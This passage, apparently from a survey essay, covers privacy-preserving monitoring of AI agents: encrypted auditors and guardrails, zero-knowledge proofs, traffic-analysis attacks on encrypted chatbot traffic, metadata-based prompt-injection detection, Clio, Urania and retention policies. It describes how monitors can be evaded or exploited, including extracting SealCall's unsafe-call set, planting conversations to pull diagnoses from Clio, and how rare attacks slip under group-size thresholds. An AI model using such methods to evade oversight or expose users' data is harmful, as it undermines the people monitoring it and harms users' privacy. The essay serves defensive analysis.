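The controller already reads the request, the call and the history. It also runs the embedding model, which takes most of the time. The controller could do the auditor's only step itself in 19 microseconds, so a company might reasonably ask why it should encrypt the vector, send it to the auditor and wait for an answer.

Luo and colleagues reply that companies already pay outside firms to detect threats to their computers, because those firms have expertise that most customers lack. An auditor could regularly update its collection of unsafe calls, improve its models and apply what it learns from many customers. Each customer would get better protection without needing its own security team.

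Expertise is a good reason to pay an outside firm, but the firm could deliver it as a download, as antivirus companies do. Sixteen vectors of 256 numbers take up about 16 kilobytes. The firm could send a new set every hour, and the customer would not have to send out any data about its agent's work.

A provider might prefer not to hand over its data. Kun (2026), in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, argues that installing a proprietary model on a customer's device risks leaking the model, and that some devices are too weak to run it. This is a fair argument for encrypted services in general, but it does not fit SealCall well because the controller already holds the trained layer. Much of SealCall's performance depends on that layer, since comparing the inputs directly without it gave an F1 score of only 0.666.

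SealCall doesn't keep the known unsafe calls secret from the controller either. If the controller submits a vector with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, the similarities it gets back are the first numbers of all the auditor's vectors. Repeating this for each position reveals the whole collection in at most 256 requests. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and say that protecting the collection would need a different protocol that returns only the verdict.

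An ordinary security firm can study the attacks it sees across its customers, but SealCall's auditor can't read the calls or even the verdicts. It would have to find new attacks elsewhere or ask customers to send it examples. It also couldn't notice that the same attacker was targeting several customers.

The experiments give little evidence that a large, well-maintained collection of known unsafe calls helps. Luo and colleagues split the data into five parts and chose how many of these calls to use separately for each round of testing. In two of the five rounds, they used just one. A real service might benefit more from a large collection, because real attacks change over time, unlike those in the benchmark. But the objection seems right for SealCall as it stands, because a company that trusts its own controller would get the same verdicts, faster and with less exposure, by running the whole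 check there.

### Guardrails inside an encrypted chatbot

Encrypted checks make more sense when the attacker controls the device that holds the key. In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider a chatbot that runs entirely under homomorphic encryption. The user encrypts a prompt, the provider's server computes an encrypted answer, and only the user can decrypt it. This protects honest users but also lets anyone try jailbreaks without the provider noticing. A check on the user's device would not help, because an attacker could remove it.

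Min and colleagues therefore run the guardrail under encryption as well. It produces an encrypted number g, which is close to 1 if the prompt seems safe and close to 0 if it seems harmful. The server then calculates

answer sent = g × (model's answer) + (1 − g) × (standard refusal) + noise

A safe prompt gets the model's answer, and a harmful one gets the refusal. Because the calculation is approximate, g might be 0.01 instead of exactly 0 for a harmful prompt, which would leave a faint trace of the forbidden answer. The noise hides that trace, and the noise shrinks to almost nothing when g is close to 1.

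In the tests, the encrypted guardrails made the same decisions as the ordinary versions 99.7% of the time. The best of the three, Llama Guard, blocked an average of 61% of attacks across six types and 1.8% of harmless prompts. It reduced the share of attacks that got a harmful answer from 11.0% to 7.1%. The other two rarely blocked harmless prompts but hardly reduced the number of harmful answers. All three let through at least 98.5% of attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages.

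The guardrails added no delay because they ran on a second graphics processor and finished before the chatbot had written its answer. They had plenty of time because the chatbot is very slow under encryption. Llama Guard needed about 140 gigabytes of extra memory when it ran separately. It could avoid this by sharing the chatbot's encrypted data, but then the system could handle only half as many requests at once.

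The server never decrypts g, so the provider doesn't learn when it has blocked a request. This avoids the leak an ordinary alarm would cause, but the provider also can't ban someone who tries a thousand jailbreaks or warn others about the attack.

### Proving that a call obeys a rule

A company could also check the call and send the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This is practical if the statement is a simple rule about numbers.

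*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that must show that a client's order is within a $10 million limit. The agent first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the order amount v without revealing it. Anyone can then use this code to compute a commitment to the limit minus v. The agent proves that both v and the limit minus v are between 0 and 2³² cents. If the order were too large, the limit minus v would be negative, and the agent could not produce a valid proof.

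A 608-byte proof took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 millisecond to check. This is far less overhead than SealCall's, and the proof doesn't depend on the agent's honesty about the calculation. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025) had already proposed proofs that an agent follows its policy, but Gopalakrishna points out that that paper's reported speeds came from a simulation.

The proof applies only to the number in the commitment. A hijacked agent could commit to $7 million and place an order for $12 million, unless trusted software reads the amount from the company's records. Gopalakrishna designed a way to verify this software using secure hardware, but has tested it only with a mock version of the hardware. The requests also reveal when the company is trading, though the amounts stay hidden.

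Other systems prove facts that are only weak evidence of safety. Jing and Qi (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, let an auditor check the format of agents' messages and their token use with less than 4.14% communication overhead, but a malicious email can have a valid format. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a proof that an agent's output closely matches a second run of the same model. The proof took 0.17 to 0.75 seconds to create, but an agent that follows an injected instruction might well follow it again in the second run.

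A rule could check part of the quotation example, such as whether the recipient is on an approved list, but not whether an email's wording is appropriate for a client. Gopalakrishna gives the latter as an example of a judgment that does not reduce to arithmetic. A language model could make that judgment, and in principle the company could prove that it ran the model correctly. But the best published method takes about 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of technical tools for governing AI, found that none of the four vendors it studied sold such proofs.

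A more basic obstacle arises if the judgment has to come from a person. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method can work for all checks that depend on an outside source, such as a doctor's opinion of someone's medical records. This holds even if the person verifying the claim has much more time than the original check took.

The proof uses an enormous table of random answers from the outside source, with one row for each possible secret. The claim being checked is that some row contains only zeros. A cheat could pick any row and pretend that its answers were all zero. A verifier can catch the cheat only by asking the source about that row, so a verifier who can catch cheats will also learn an honest person's secret. Real judgments are not random, so the theorem does not rule out private methods for particular kinds of check.

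Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around the problem. If the outside source digitally signs each answer, the company can prove to the auditor that it holds a valid signed approval without revealing what was approved. In the quotation example, a manager would still have to read the email, but could then sign an approval, and the auditor would learn only that the email had passed.

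## What encrypted traffic and activity records reveal

SealCall's auditor can see when an agent's calls arrive but can't read them. An internet provider, or anyone else who carries an agent's encrypted traffic, can also see how large each message is and where it goes. If timing, size and destination reveal enough about what an agent is doing, a company could use them to look for attacks without opening any messages, but a stranger on the same network could also use them to learn about the company's work.

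### What encryption leaves visible

Most websites and AI services encrypt their traffic with TLS. A message encrypted this way is as long as the original plus a small constant (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025, *Whisper Leak*).

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Anyone watching the connection can estimate the length of each token from the size of the encrypted packets, and in 2024 Roy Weiss and colleagues used those lengths to reconstruct parts of chatbots' answers. The time between tokens also gives clues about the text, because some services produce predictable words faster than unusual ones.

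Agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows traffic recorded during several typical tasks. When an agent makes an image, some text arrives first, followed by a pause and then a large burst of data. Writing and running code produces a long exchange in several steps, while plain conversation produces a fairly even flow.

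The observer can also see the address of each server. Suppose the agent in the quotation example runs on the company's computer. The observer would see it contact the mail server, then the model provider, then the mail server again with a larger upload, and could reasonably guess that it had read an email and replied with an attachment. If the agent ran on the provider's servers instead, the observer would see only the traffic between the user and the provider.

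### Identifying the agent and guessing the user's job

Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested how much an observer could learn in that second, harder case. They chose 50 popular GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and tools. A program sent each one up to 150 different prompts through a web browser, and the researchers kept recordings of the traffic from 7,311 conversations. They cut each recording into 1,800 time slices and counted the packets (the small units in which data crosses the internet) and bytes going each way. They then trained a neural network called AgentPrint to use these counts to tell the agents apart.

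AgentPrint identified the agent with an average F1 score of 0.866 when the test included only the 50 agents, and 0.848 when it included others too. Both scores are based on all of the browser's traffic, including visits to outside sites that the agent linked to. With only the traffic to and from ChatGPT, they fell to 0.824 and 0.812.

The test was easier than real surveillance in some ways. The researchers left out GPTs that behaved like ordinary chatbots, discarded short text-only conversations, and assumed that each user talked to one agent at a time and did nothing else online. Only 428 of the recordings came from agents outside the 50, so the results don't show how often AgentPrint would misidentify ordinary ChatGPT use.

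The second part of the study tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they use. The researchers used language models to simulate a working day for people in 923 occupations and select the agents each would use. Their method then predicted which of about a dozen broad job categories each simulated user belonged to. The correct category was among its top three predictions 58.9% of the time across all occupations, and 73.9% of the time for occupations where language models are most useful.

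The 73.9% is partly due to some categories being much larger than others. Always guessing the same three categories (managers, clerks and service workers, and medical workers) would have been right for 51.7% of the same users. The method's first guess was right 41.2% of the time, compared with 21.2% for always guessing managers. It did very well on managers and medical workers, but its first guess was never right for legal workers.

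The study also included 49 real people, and the right category was in the top three for 69.1% of them. But they only gave their preferences among 55 agents, and nobody recorded their traffic. The study therefore showed separately that traffic can identify an agent and that a list of agents gives some information about a person's job, but it did not infer a real person's job from their traffic.

### Recognising one sensitive question

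McDonald and Bar Or at Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on a particular topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each one to 28 commercial models up to 100 times. They also asked 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted answers, keeping 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

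The study scores each attack by the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises its precision across all levels of recall. A perfect attack would score 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. The best attack scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models and lowest for Amazon's Nova Lite, at 71.2%. Attacks usually needed only packet sizes to work.

All 100 versions are nearly the same question, so the answers are probably very similar. The test therefore shows that an eavesdropper can recognise one expected question when it is reworded. Recognising a broad topic such as financial crime or political dissent could be much harder.

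An eavesdropper would also have to find the question among far more unrelated traffic. McDonald and Bar Or projected that if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on the target topic, an attack on 17 of the models could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. For eight of those models, it could find half of the target conversations.

These projections rest on little data. For four models, projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when recall rises to 50%. That is what a single false alarm would do if the test contained a fifth of the Quora questions, or about 2,343:

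0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10,000 ÷ 2,343) ≈ 10.5%

If so, "100% precision" means no false alarms in roughly 2,300 questions. A true rate of one false alarm in 800 could produce that result by chance. At that rate, an eavesdropper who found 20% of the target conversations would be wrong about more than 98% of the people flagged. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same research, warns that the precision figures are projections limited by the amount of data. It also says attacks should improve with more data, as they did in a larger test on one model.

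### Padding, batching and fake packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures. Padding adds random text of varying length to each message, batching sends several tokens together, and packet injection mixes in fake messages. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

| Countermeasure | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
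| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Somewhat larger messages |
| Batching five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in chunks |
| Packet injection | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Batching worked much better for most of the other models in the simulation. But in practice, two of Alibaba's models already sent about four tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99% on both.

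The researchers told providers about the problem in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed it by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random text to each streamed message, and Mistral does something similar. Some other providers declined to act or never replied.

Microsoft considers the attack on its own service no longer practical, although the score is still 92.9%. An attack can score that high and still perform very poorly on rare topics. In the main test, the same model scored 93.4%, but its projected precision was only 2.3% at 10% recall, so about 98% of the people an eavesdropper flagged would have been false positives.

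Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, examined seven common ways of building an AI application and found full defences in only one. In tests on medical and legal applications, they recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation, despite padding and batching. The attack assumes that the attacker can use the same application and collect examples of its traffic beforehand, as a colleague or another customer could.

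### Teams of agents

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) extended this work to cooperating agents in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They recorded encrypted traffic between a language model and teams of two to five agents. The teams worked on ten kinds of task, including fixing software bugs, analysing contracts and reasoning about medical cases. A classifier identified the kind of task about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

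Traffic from just one agent was enough for 66.5% accuracy when the agents all talked to each other, and 78% when a central planner coordinated them. With every measurement of size removed, leaving mainly the timing and order of messages, accuracy was still between 54% and 59%, so padding messages to disguise their size would not hide what a team of agents is doing.

However, all the agents used the same small model on the researchers' own server, without the noise of a real network. Accuracy at identifying tasks also fell to 52% when the classifier was trained on teams with one structure and tested on teams with the other. An eavesdropper who didn't know how a company had set up its agents would probably be less accurate than the headline figures.

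### What a company can find without reading content

A company has better records of its own agents than an eavesdropper does. It can log which tools each agent calls and how often, which servers it contacts, how many tokens it uses and how many times it retries. In principle, the company could use these records to detect a stolen API key being used from a new country, or an agent that suddenly opens payroll files.

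The security vendor Security Arsenal recommends looking for accounts and API keys whose request volumes don't fit their history. This check would catch a thief who uses one key heavily, but a legitimate overnight job could trigger the same alert. The check could also miss an attacker who rotates between stolen keys, like the hacktivist in Anthropic's threat report.

The servers that programs connect to can help a company find agents it doesn't know about. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, built a Windows program that looks for employees' unapproved agents without reading any content. They tested it on 12 artificial agents and on "behavioural twins", which run the same code but connect to a service unrelated to AI. Two simple rules based on behaviour, such as looking for a program that stays connected to a remote server while running commands, wrongly flagged every twin.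 The Windows program, which also checks whether the server belongs to an AI service, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs.

The program can miss agents, though. Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so it has to check the computer's temporary list of recently visited server names, whose entries last one to five minutes. A single scan had only about a one in three chance of catching an agent that worked intermittently. The test also covered only one computer. Finding an agent is much easier than working out whether someone has hijacked it.

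*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares attack detection with and without access to content. Its main dataset had 605 harmless agent sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had tampered with what a tool received or returned. One version of the detector used only the tool names, the length of each response and a short code computed from the arguments. Given one attacked session and one harmless one, it rated the attacked session as more suspicious 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With embeddings of the content, this rose to 89%, and a different type of classifier reached 97.5%.

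Detection from metadata worked badly because the attacks mostly left the metadata unchanged. If an attacker swaps one file path for another, the agent still calls the same tools in the same order, as in the quotation example. The figures for detection from content may be too high. All the attacked sessions came from one language model and the harmless ones from eight, so a detector could partly have learned to recognise that model's style.

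Zavrak also found that testing a metadata detector on tasks it was trained on inflates its score. The sessions covered 80 tasks, and when the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, the score rose from 64% to 90% because the detector had learned which tools normally go with which task. A company whose agents do the same few jobs every day might benefit from this, but the higher score is a poor guide to how well the detector would catch attacks on new tasks.

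### The claim that discarding text costs only 1.4 points

Another experiment seems to contradict these results. DeepHub IMBA, in *Can Prompt Injection Be Detected Without Storing Conversation Logs?*, reports that an attack detector's F1 score fell only from 0.982 to 0.968 without any information about what the text said. Data Party THU describes the same experiment in *Can LLM Attack Detection Work Without Storing Any Conversation Text?*. Both articles are republished summaries that don't name the original researchers, and they describe some of the tested configurations differently. The result therefore needs follow-up before it can be treated as established.

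The system reads each message, computes 28 measurements, and then deletes the text. Storing only numbers reduces what a thief could later steal, but even if the results are right, they don't show that the system works without reading conversations. Seventeen of the measurements, such as how closely a message resembles known jailbreaks, depend on the wording. The other 11 cover things like retries and growth in token use, and the score of 0.968 comes from those alone.

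The choice of attacks probably explains much of the good result. A language model generated the conversations from five attack scenarios and three harmless ones. One type of attack retried repeatedly after refusals, another filled the model's context with text, and a third made abnormal sequences of tool calls. Counting retries, tokens and calls will naturally catch these. The articles also don't mention testing the detector on scenarios it hadn't seen in training, where Zavrak's metadata detector did much worse.

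Data Party THU misreads the result when it adds that such a system "can still detect roughly 98.5% of attacks". The 98.5% is roughly one F1 score divided by the other, not the share of attacks caught.

Metadata can reveal noisy attacks, such as those that cause hundreds of retries or a sudden rise in token use, but it gives only weak evidence of a single altered tool call. Abbasi and colleagues found that detection based on metadata also produces many false alarms. Zavrak cites another detector, based on standard activity logs, that wrongly flagged two-thirds of harmless data.

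### Attacks and innocent activity leave similar traces

Pouryousef and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of what traffic reveals about attacks and about other users. In a separate test, they used only the encrypted answers to sort single prompts into six categories. One category was adversarial requests, and the others were ordinary work such as summarising, coding and logic puzzles. The classifier found 71% of the adversarial requests, with a precision of 66%, and 80% of the summary requests, with a precision of 76%. Anyone using it to look for attackers would therefore also identify people asking for summaries, and more reliably.

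It would also be a poor alarm. Adversarial requests made up a sixth of the test, so those figures imply a false positive rate of about 7%. In the earlier example of a company with 100 attacks in a million calls a day, it would catch 71 attacks and raise about 72,000 false alarms. The test had only ten different adversarial prompts, so its accuracy on other attacks could be quite different.

Padding hides traffic patterns from a company's own network monitor as well as from eavesdroppers, so it doesn't resolve the conflict between monitoring and privacy. The company could instead use its gateway logs, which padding doesn't affect. Outsiders still couldn't see the patterns, but the company would have a detailed record of what its employees do.

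That record can be sensitive even if it contains only the names of agents. Zhang, Deng and colleagues used a language model to assess 12,432 GPTs. It classified 110 as directly revealing something about a user's health and another 346 as hinting at it. An employee who opens one of these at work reveals something private to the employer, even if nobody stores the conversation. Canale and Soulis's program shows employees a notice to acknowledge when it finds an agent, so the monitoring is at least visible to them.

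## Clio: summaries of use in place of conversations

A log of tool names and message counts leaves out what people asked their agents to do. Clio, which Anthropic published in December 2024, keeps some of that content, but only in summaries of groups of similar conversations. An analyst might see that several hundred people wanted help with crossword puzzles without seeing what any of them wrote. Clio was an early published attempt to look for misuse using such summaries. Anthropic still uses it, and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

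### How Clio groups conversations

In *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a small Claude model reads each conversation in a sample and answers questions about it, such as what the user asked for and in which language. The paper calls these answers facets. The model has instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details, so one facet for the quotation example might be "The user asked the assistant to send a quotation to a customer."

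Clio computes an embedding of each facet and sorts the embeddings into a set number of groups using k-means, a standard algorithm. It drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A larger Claude model then reads 50 random facets from each remaining group and 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description of the group. Finally, a model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2.

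Analysts see only the titles, descriptions and totals. The conversations and embeddings stay in a restricted environment, so anyone trying to recover text from the embeddings would first need access to that environment. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 broad topics in 15 languages. Clio grouped the conversations and matched each group to a topic, which put 94% of the conversations under the right one, compared with 5% for guessing. On another 19,488 conversations about 18 kinds of harmful activity, it got 84% right. Tamkin and colleagues think part of the drop came from Claude's tendency to avoid such subjects, which made the test conversations worse.

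These scores show that Clio can sort conversations by subject. They are weak evidence that it can distinguish an attack from ordinary work on the same subject, because the test did not require it to do so.

People also checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. The main errors were in long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some of the requests. Agents' sessions are often long and varied, so Clio might do worse on them.

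The privacy test used 5,000 real conversations. A Claude model acting as auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The auditor had correctly judged 98% of 1,237 test examples, roughly half of which contained invented private details.

However, if the groups averaged 100 conversations, as the paper assumes when it estimates costs, the 5,000 conversations produced only about 50 descriptions to check. Even if 3% of all descriptions leaked something, about one in five samples of 50 would contain no leaks. The test also used the same kind of auditor that Clio uses to remove bad descriptions, so it would miss any private detail that the auditor does not classify as private.

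### Abuse across many accounts

Clio is most useful against activity that looks harmless in any single conversation. In September 2024, according to Anthropic's blog post *Clio* (2024), the system revealed a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were automated and working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them.

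In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get Claude to engage in sexually explicit role-play. Clio also helped Anthropic find accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text, but Clio still grouped their summaries together.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, and the researchers looked for groups of conversations where its ratings differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They had also wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking about network security, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

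This comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct. They agreed fairly well with human ratings of 200 conversations (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect), but some apparent classifier errors could be Claude's mistakes.

### From a group back to an account

Anthropic could not have banned the spammers if all of Clio's privacy protections had been on. When it uses Clio for safety, it turns off the minimum group size and the privacy audit, and it can link results to individual accounts. The 2024 privacy test is therefore a poor guide to what staff looking for misuse can see.

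Only a few authorised staff may view these results. If a group looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team may read conversations flagged as breaking the rules and decide whether to remove the accounts. In 2024, Anthropic said it took no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone, because a group can include people who have done nothing wrong. It also excluded some customers from Clio, including trusted organisations with zero data retention.

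Letting a few staff read only flagged conversations seems a reasonable compromise for a consumer chatbot, as long as Anthropic follows its access rules, and users have to trust that it does.

### How a single attack disappears

Suppose a company runs Clio on a million agent sessions with a minimum group size of 50 (Anthropic does not publish its real minimum). In one session, a malicious email gets an agent to send out the internal price list.

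Clio might summarize that session only as the agent sending a quotation. It would put the summary in a group of, for example, 1,000, with the rest about ordinary quotations. The model that writes the group's description reads 50 of the 1,000 summaries, so it has a 5% chance of reading this one, and it is instructed to describe what most of them have in common.

If the summary did mention the malicious email, the session might form a group of its own, which Clio would drop for being too small. Clio would also drop a group of 40 such attacks. It would keep a group of 60, but only if it processed every session. If it sampled one session in ten, the attacker would need about 500 victims before the group was likely to reach the minimum.

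Turning off the minimum, as Anthropic does for safety, would keep the group of 40 in the results but would not reveal the single attack hidden among 1,000 quotations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. They also keep the number of groups secret, because an attacker could use that number to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

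Anthropic has a second method, hierarchical summarisation, for agents that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, which can reveal a click farm whose individual clicks look harmless. The method can also flag harmful use that nobody had described in advance, and people review what it flags. But Anthropic applies the same access rules to these summaries as to the original text, so it evidently does not regard a summary of one person's activity as anonymous.

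### Outside researchers and the 2026 privacy audit

In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers use the system for the first time. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each chose their own questions and received group descriptions from about 250,000 conversations. METR's conversations came from Claude Code, so they included agents at work. The studies left out business customers.

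These were studies of how people use AI, but they also turned up misuse. Anthropic says it passes such findings to its Safeguards team in aggregated form. It also admits that badly worded questions can produce misleading groups, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), if Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where there is none. A company that used such a question to look for attacks would get many false alarms.

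Anthropic also gave the group descriptions to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project whose distinctive wording remained in the description. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially for future studies. This should improve privacy, but it will also hide more of the rare behaviour that monitoring is meant to find.

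A minimum group size does not always hide a small group. In the appendix's example, 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so anyone can work out that the one left out showed high frustration.

### Extracting a diagnosis

The Imperial researchers worked only from published results. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) considered an attacker who can also add conversations to the data before Clio processes it. They attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's. Their targets were 100 artificial medical conversations, mixed with 1,000 real conversations from a public dataset. The attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to find out which of 47 diseases the person had.

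In the paper's headline result, the attack extracted the disease from up to 65% of the conversations with nearly 100% precision, but this was with Alibaba's Qwen models in place of Claude. With Claude models, which Clio actually uses, the attacker could give a confident answer for 17% of targets, and all of those answers were right. The success rate with Claude was 39% when guesses were included, but an attacker who never saw Clio's output would have guessed right 22% of the time.

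The attack got much harder as the dataset grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of targets for whom the attack gave a confident answer fell from 26% with 1,000 conversations to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. That 2% is two people out of 100, so the perfect precision at that size is based on two cases. Exposing two diagnoses would still be a serious failure for a system that is supposed to reveal none.

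In a separate test, the attack recovered secret API keys from 56 of 100 artificial coding conversations. The conversations included instructions for the model to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the keys easier to recover than they would be in practice.

Annamalai and colleagues gave Clio's privacy auditor 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top score for privacy, on the grounds that they contained no names or places and that age and gender are common details. But a colleague who already knew someone's age, gender and a few symptoms could learn the diagnosis, even though a stranger couldn't identify the person from those details. The auditor's failure also weakens the 2024 finding that no descriptions contained private information, since that finding came from a similar auditor.

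Anthropic thinks an attacker could plant conversations, but that this would be far too difficult to be worth the effort. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, takes a random sample from a very large volume of traffic, and has staff check every description before release. Sampling is probably the best of these defences. If a study used one conversation in 100, a given target conversation would have a 1% chance of being included.

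Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study in advance, and that criminals already create large numbers of conversations with Claude. They are right that the Imperial audit did not test this. But the published experiments do not show that the attack would work on a real study, and its success falls sharply with size, which suggests that it would rarely expose any particular person.

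Nobody can say how often Clio leaks private information, because each of its filters depends on how a language model behaves and none of them gives a mathematical limit on what can leak. Ted, a privacy blogger, explains in *Research highlight* that he had thought such a limit might be overkill for Clio until this attack appeared.

### Urania and the cost of a guarantee

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a similar system at Google that uses differential privacy to set such a limit. Urania adds noise when it chooses the centres of the groups and when it counts their members. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword totals. Another model writes the description from the most common keywords, without seeing any conversation or summary. The guarantee therefore holds even if the models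 ignore their instructions.

Urania's privacy protection makes its summaries less detailed. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio on the same public conversations and measured how many of the Clio version's topics also appeared in Urania's output. The privacy budgets in the table are totals across all of Urania's steps.

| Total budget ε | Share of topics kept | Number of groups |
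|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | not reported |
| 17 | 72% | about 3,700 |
| 14 | 46% | about 3,300 |
| 8 | 27% | not reported |
| 5 | 8% | about 300 |

Even ε = 5 is a fairly loose limit, since a result can be about 148 times as likely with a given conversation as without it. At that setting, Urania lost more than nine-tenths of the topics.

The descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio version filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". "Russian" may not have been on the keyword list. The same problem would arise with a new type of attack, because no keyword for it would exist yet.

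A language model that compared the two sets of descriptions chose Urania's as better 62% to 70% of the time. But both sets scored poorly when a model rated them separately, averaging below 1.4 out of 5.

Liu and colleagues also tried to detect from the output whether one sensitive conversation was among 100. Their detector scored 0.58 against the Clio version and 0.53 against Urania, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With only 200 runs, that gap could easily be due to chance. The attack by Annamalai and colleagues is a better test. With Claude models, it was right 100% of the time against Clio, 65% against Urania at ε = 50, and 48% at ε = 25. Peter Kairouz of Google worked on both papers, so the comparison is not independent.

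Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, not one person. If someone has ten conversations in the data, the limit for that person loosens tenfold, from ε = 5 to ε = 50. People who use agents all day could have hundreds of conversations in the data.

Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) uses it to study people's requests to make and edit images. Urania suits that kind of research better than catching attackers, because it never reveals which conversations belong to which group. It might have shown Anthropic that spam was increasing, but it could not have shown which accounts were responsible.

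## Anthropic and OpenAI: monitoring customers whose data they do not keep

Clio needs stored conversations, so it can't help with customers whose conversations Anthropic never keeps. Many banks, hospitals and law firms insist on zero data retention, and the automated checks compatible with it looked at only one request at a time. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced monitoring that covers many sessions. Software still reads the conversations in both systems, but the customer controls where the records are kept and which people can open them.

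### The dispute over 30 days of records

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring organisations with zero data retention to give it up to use its most capable models. Anthropic would keep their prompts and responses for 30 days, or Amazon or Google would if the customer used Claude through their cloud. By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the records. If automated systems flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log would record each access. Anthropic promised to delete everything after 30 days except flagged conversations and anything the law required it to keep.

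Customers objected even with these limits. Some complaints were mostly about compliance rather than Anthropic's staff reading the data. A company that lets another vendor hold sensitive data has to notify its own customers, update its contracts, and meet its internal rules about storage and auditing. Anthropic says the businesses it spoke to generally understood the safety case for retention, but many found it hard to use models that required it.

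Anthropic had expected this, writing in an August risk report that the policy "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes the report and describes how OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing the following week, on 19 August, and promised to keep offering zero retention. OpenAI's announcement criticised "some recent frontier-model deployments" that required retention, without naming Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal interpreted the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

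Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, along with two new models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they can now do so in their own cloud accounts, as The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* explains. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, is less precise and presents EFS as a retreat after pressure from businesses.

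EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary zero retention for about twelve weeks, until it was. Yet the company had argued that retention was essential for catching attacks spread over many requests. It may have thought that the eligible customers were unlikely to cause trouble, or it may have accepted more risk to keep their business.

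*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the public beta of EFS arrived in late November. OpenAI had planned to start rolling out its own system, Private Safety Processing, and publish a technical white paper in September. The paper does not appear to have come out by early December, so most of what outsiders know about the system comes from OpenAI's August announcement.

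### One conversation in each system

Suppose a criminal steals a manufacturer's API key and uses it for several days to look for weaknesses in another company's network. Meanwhile, the manufacturer's own agents are sending quotations to customers.

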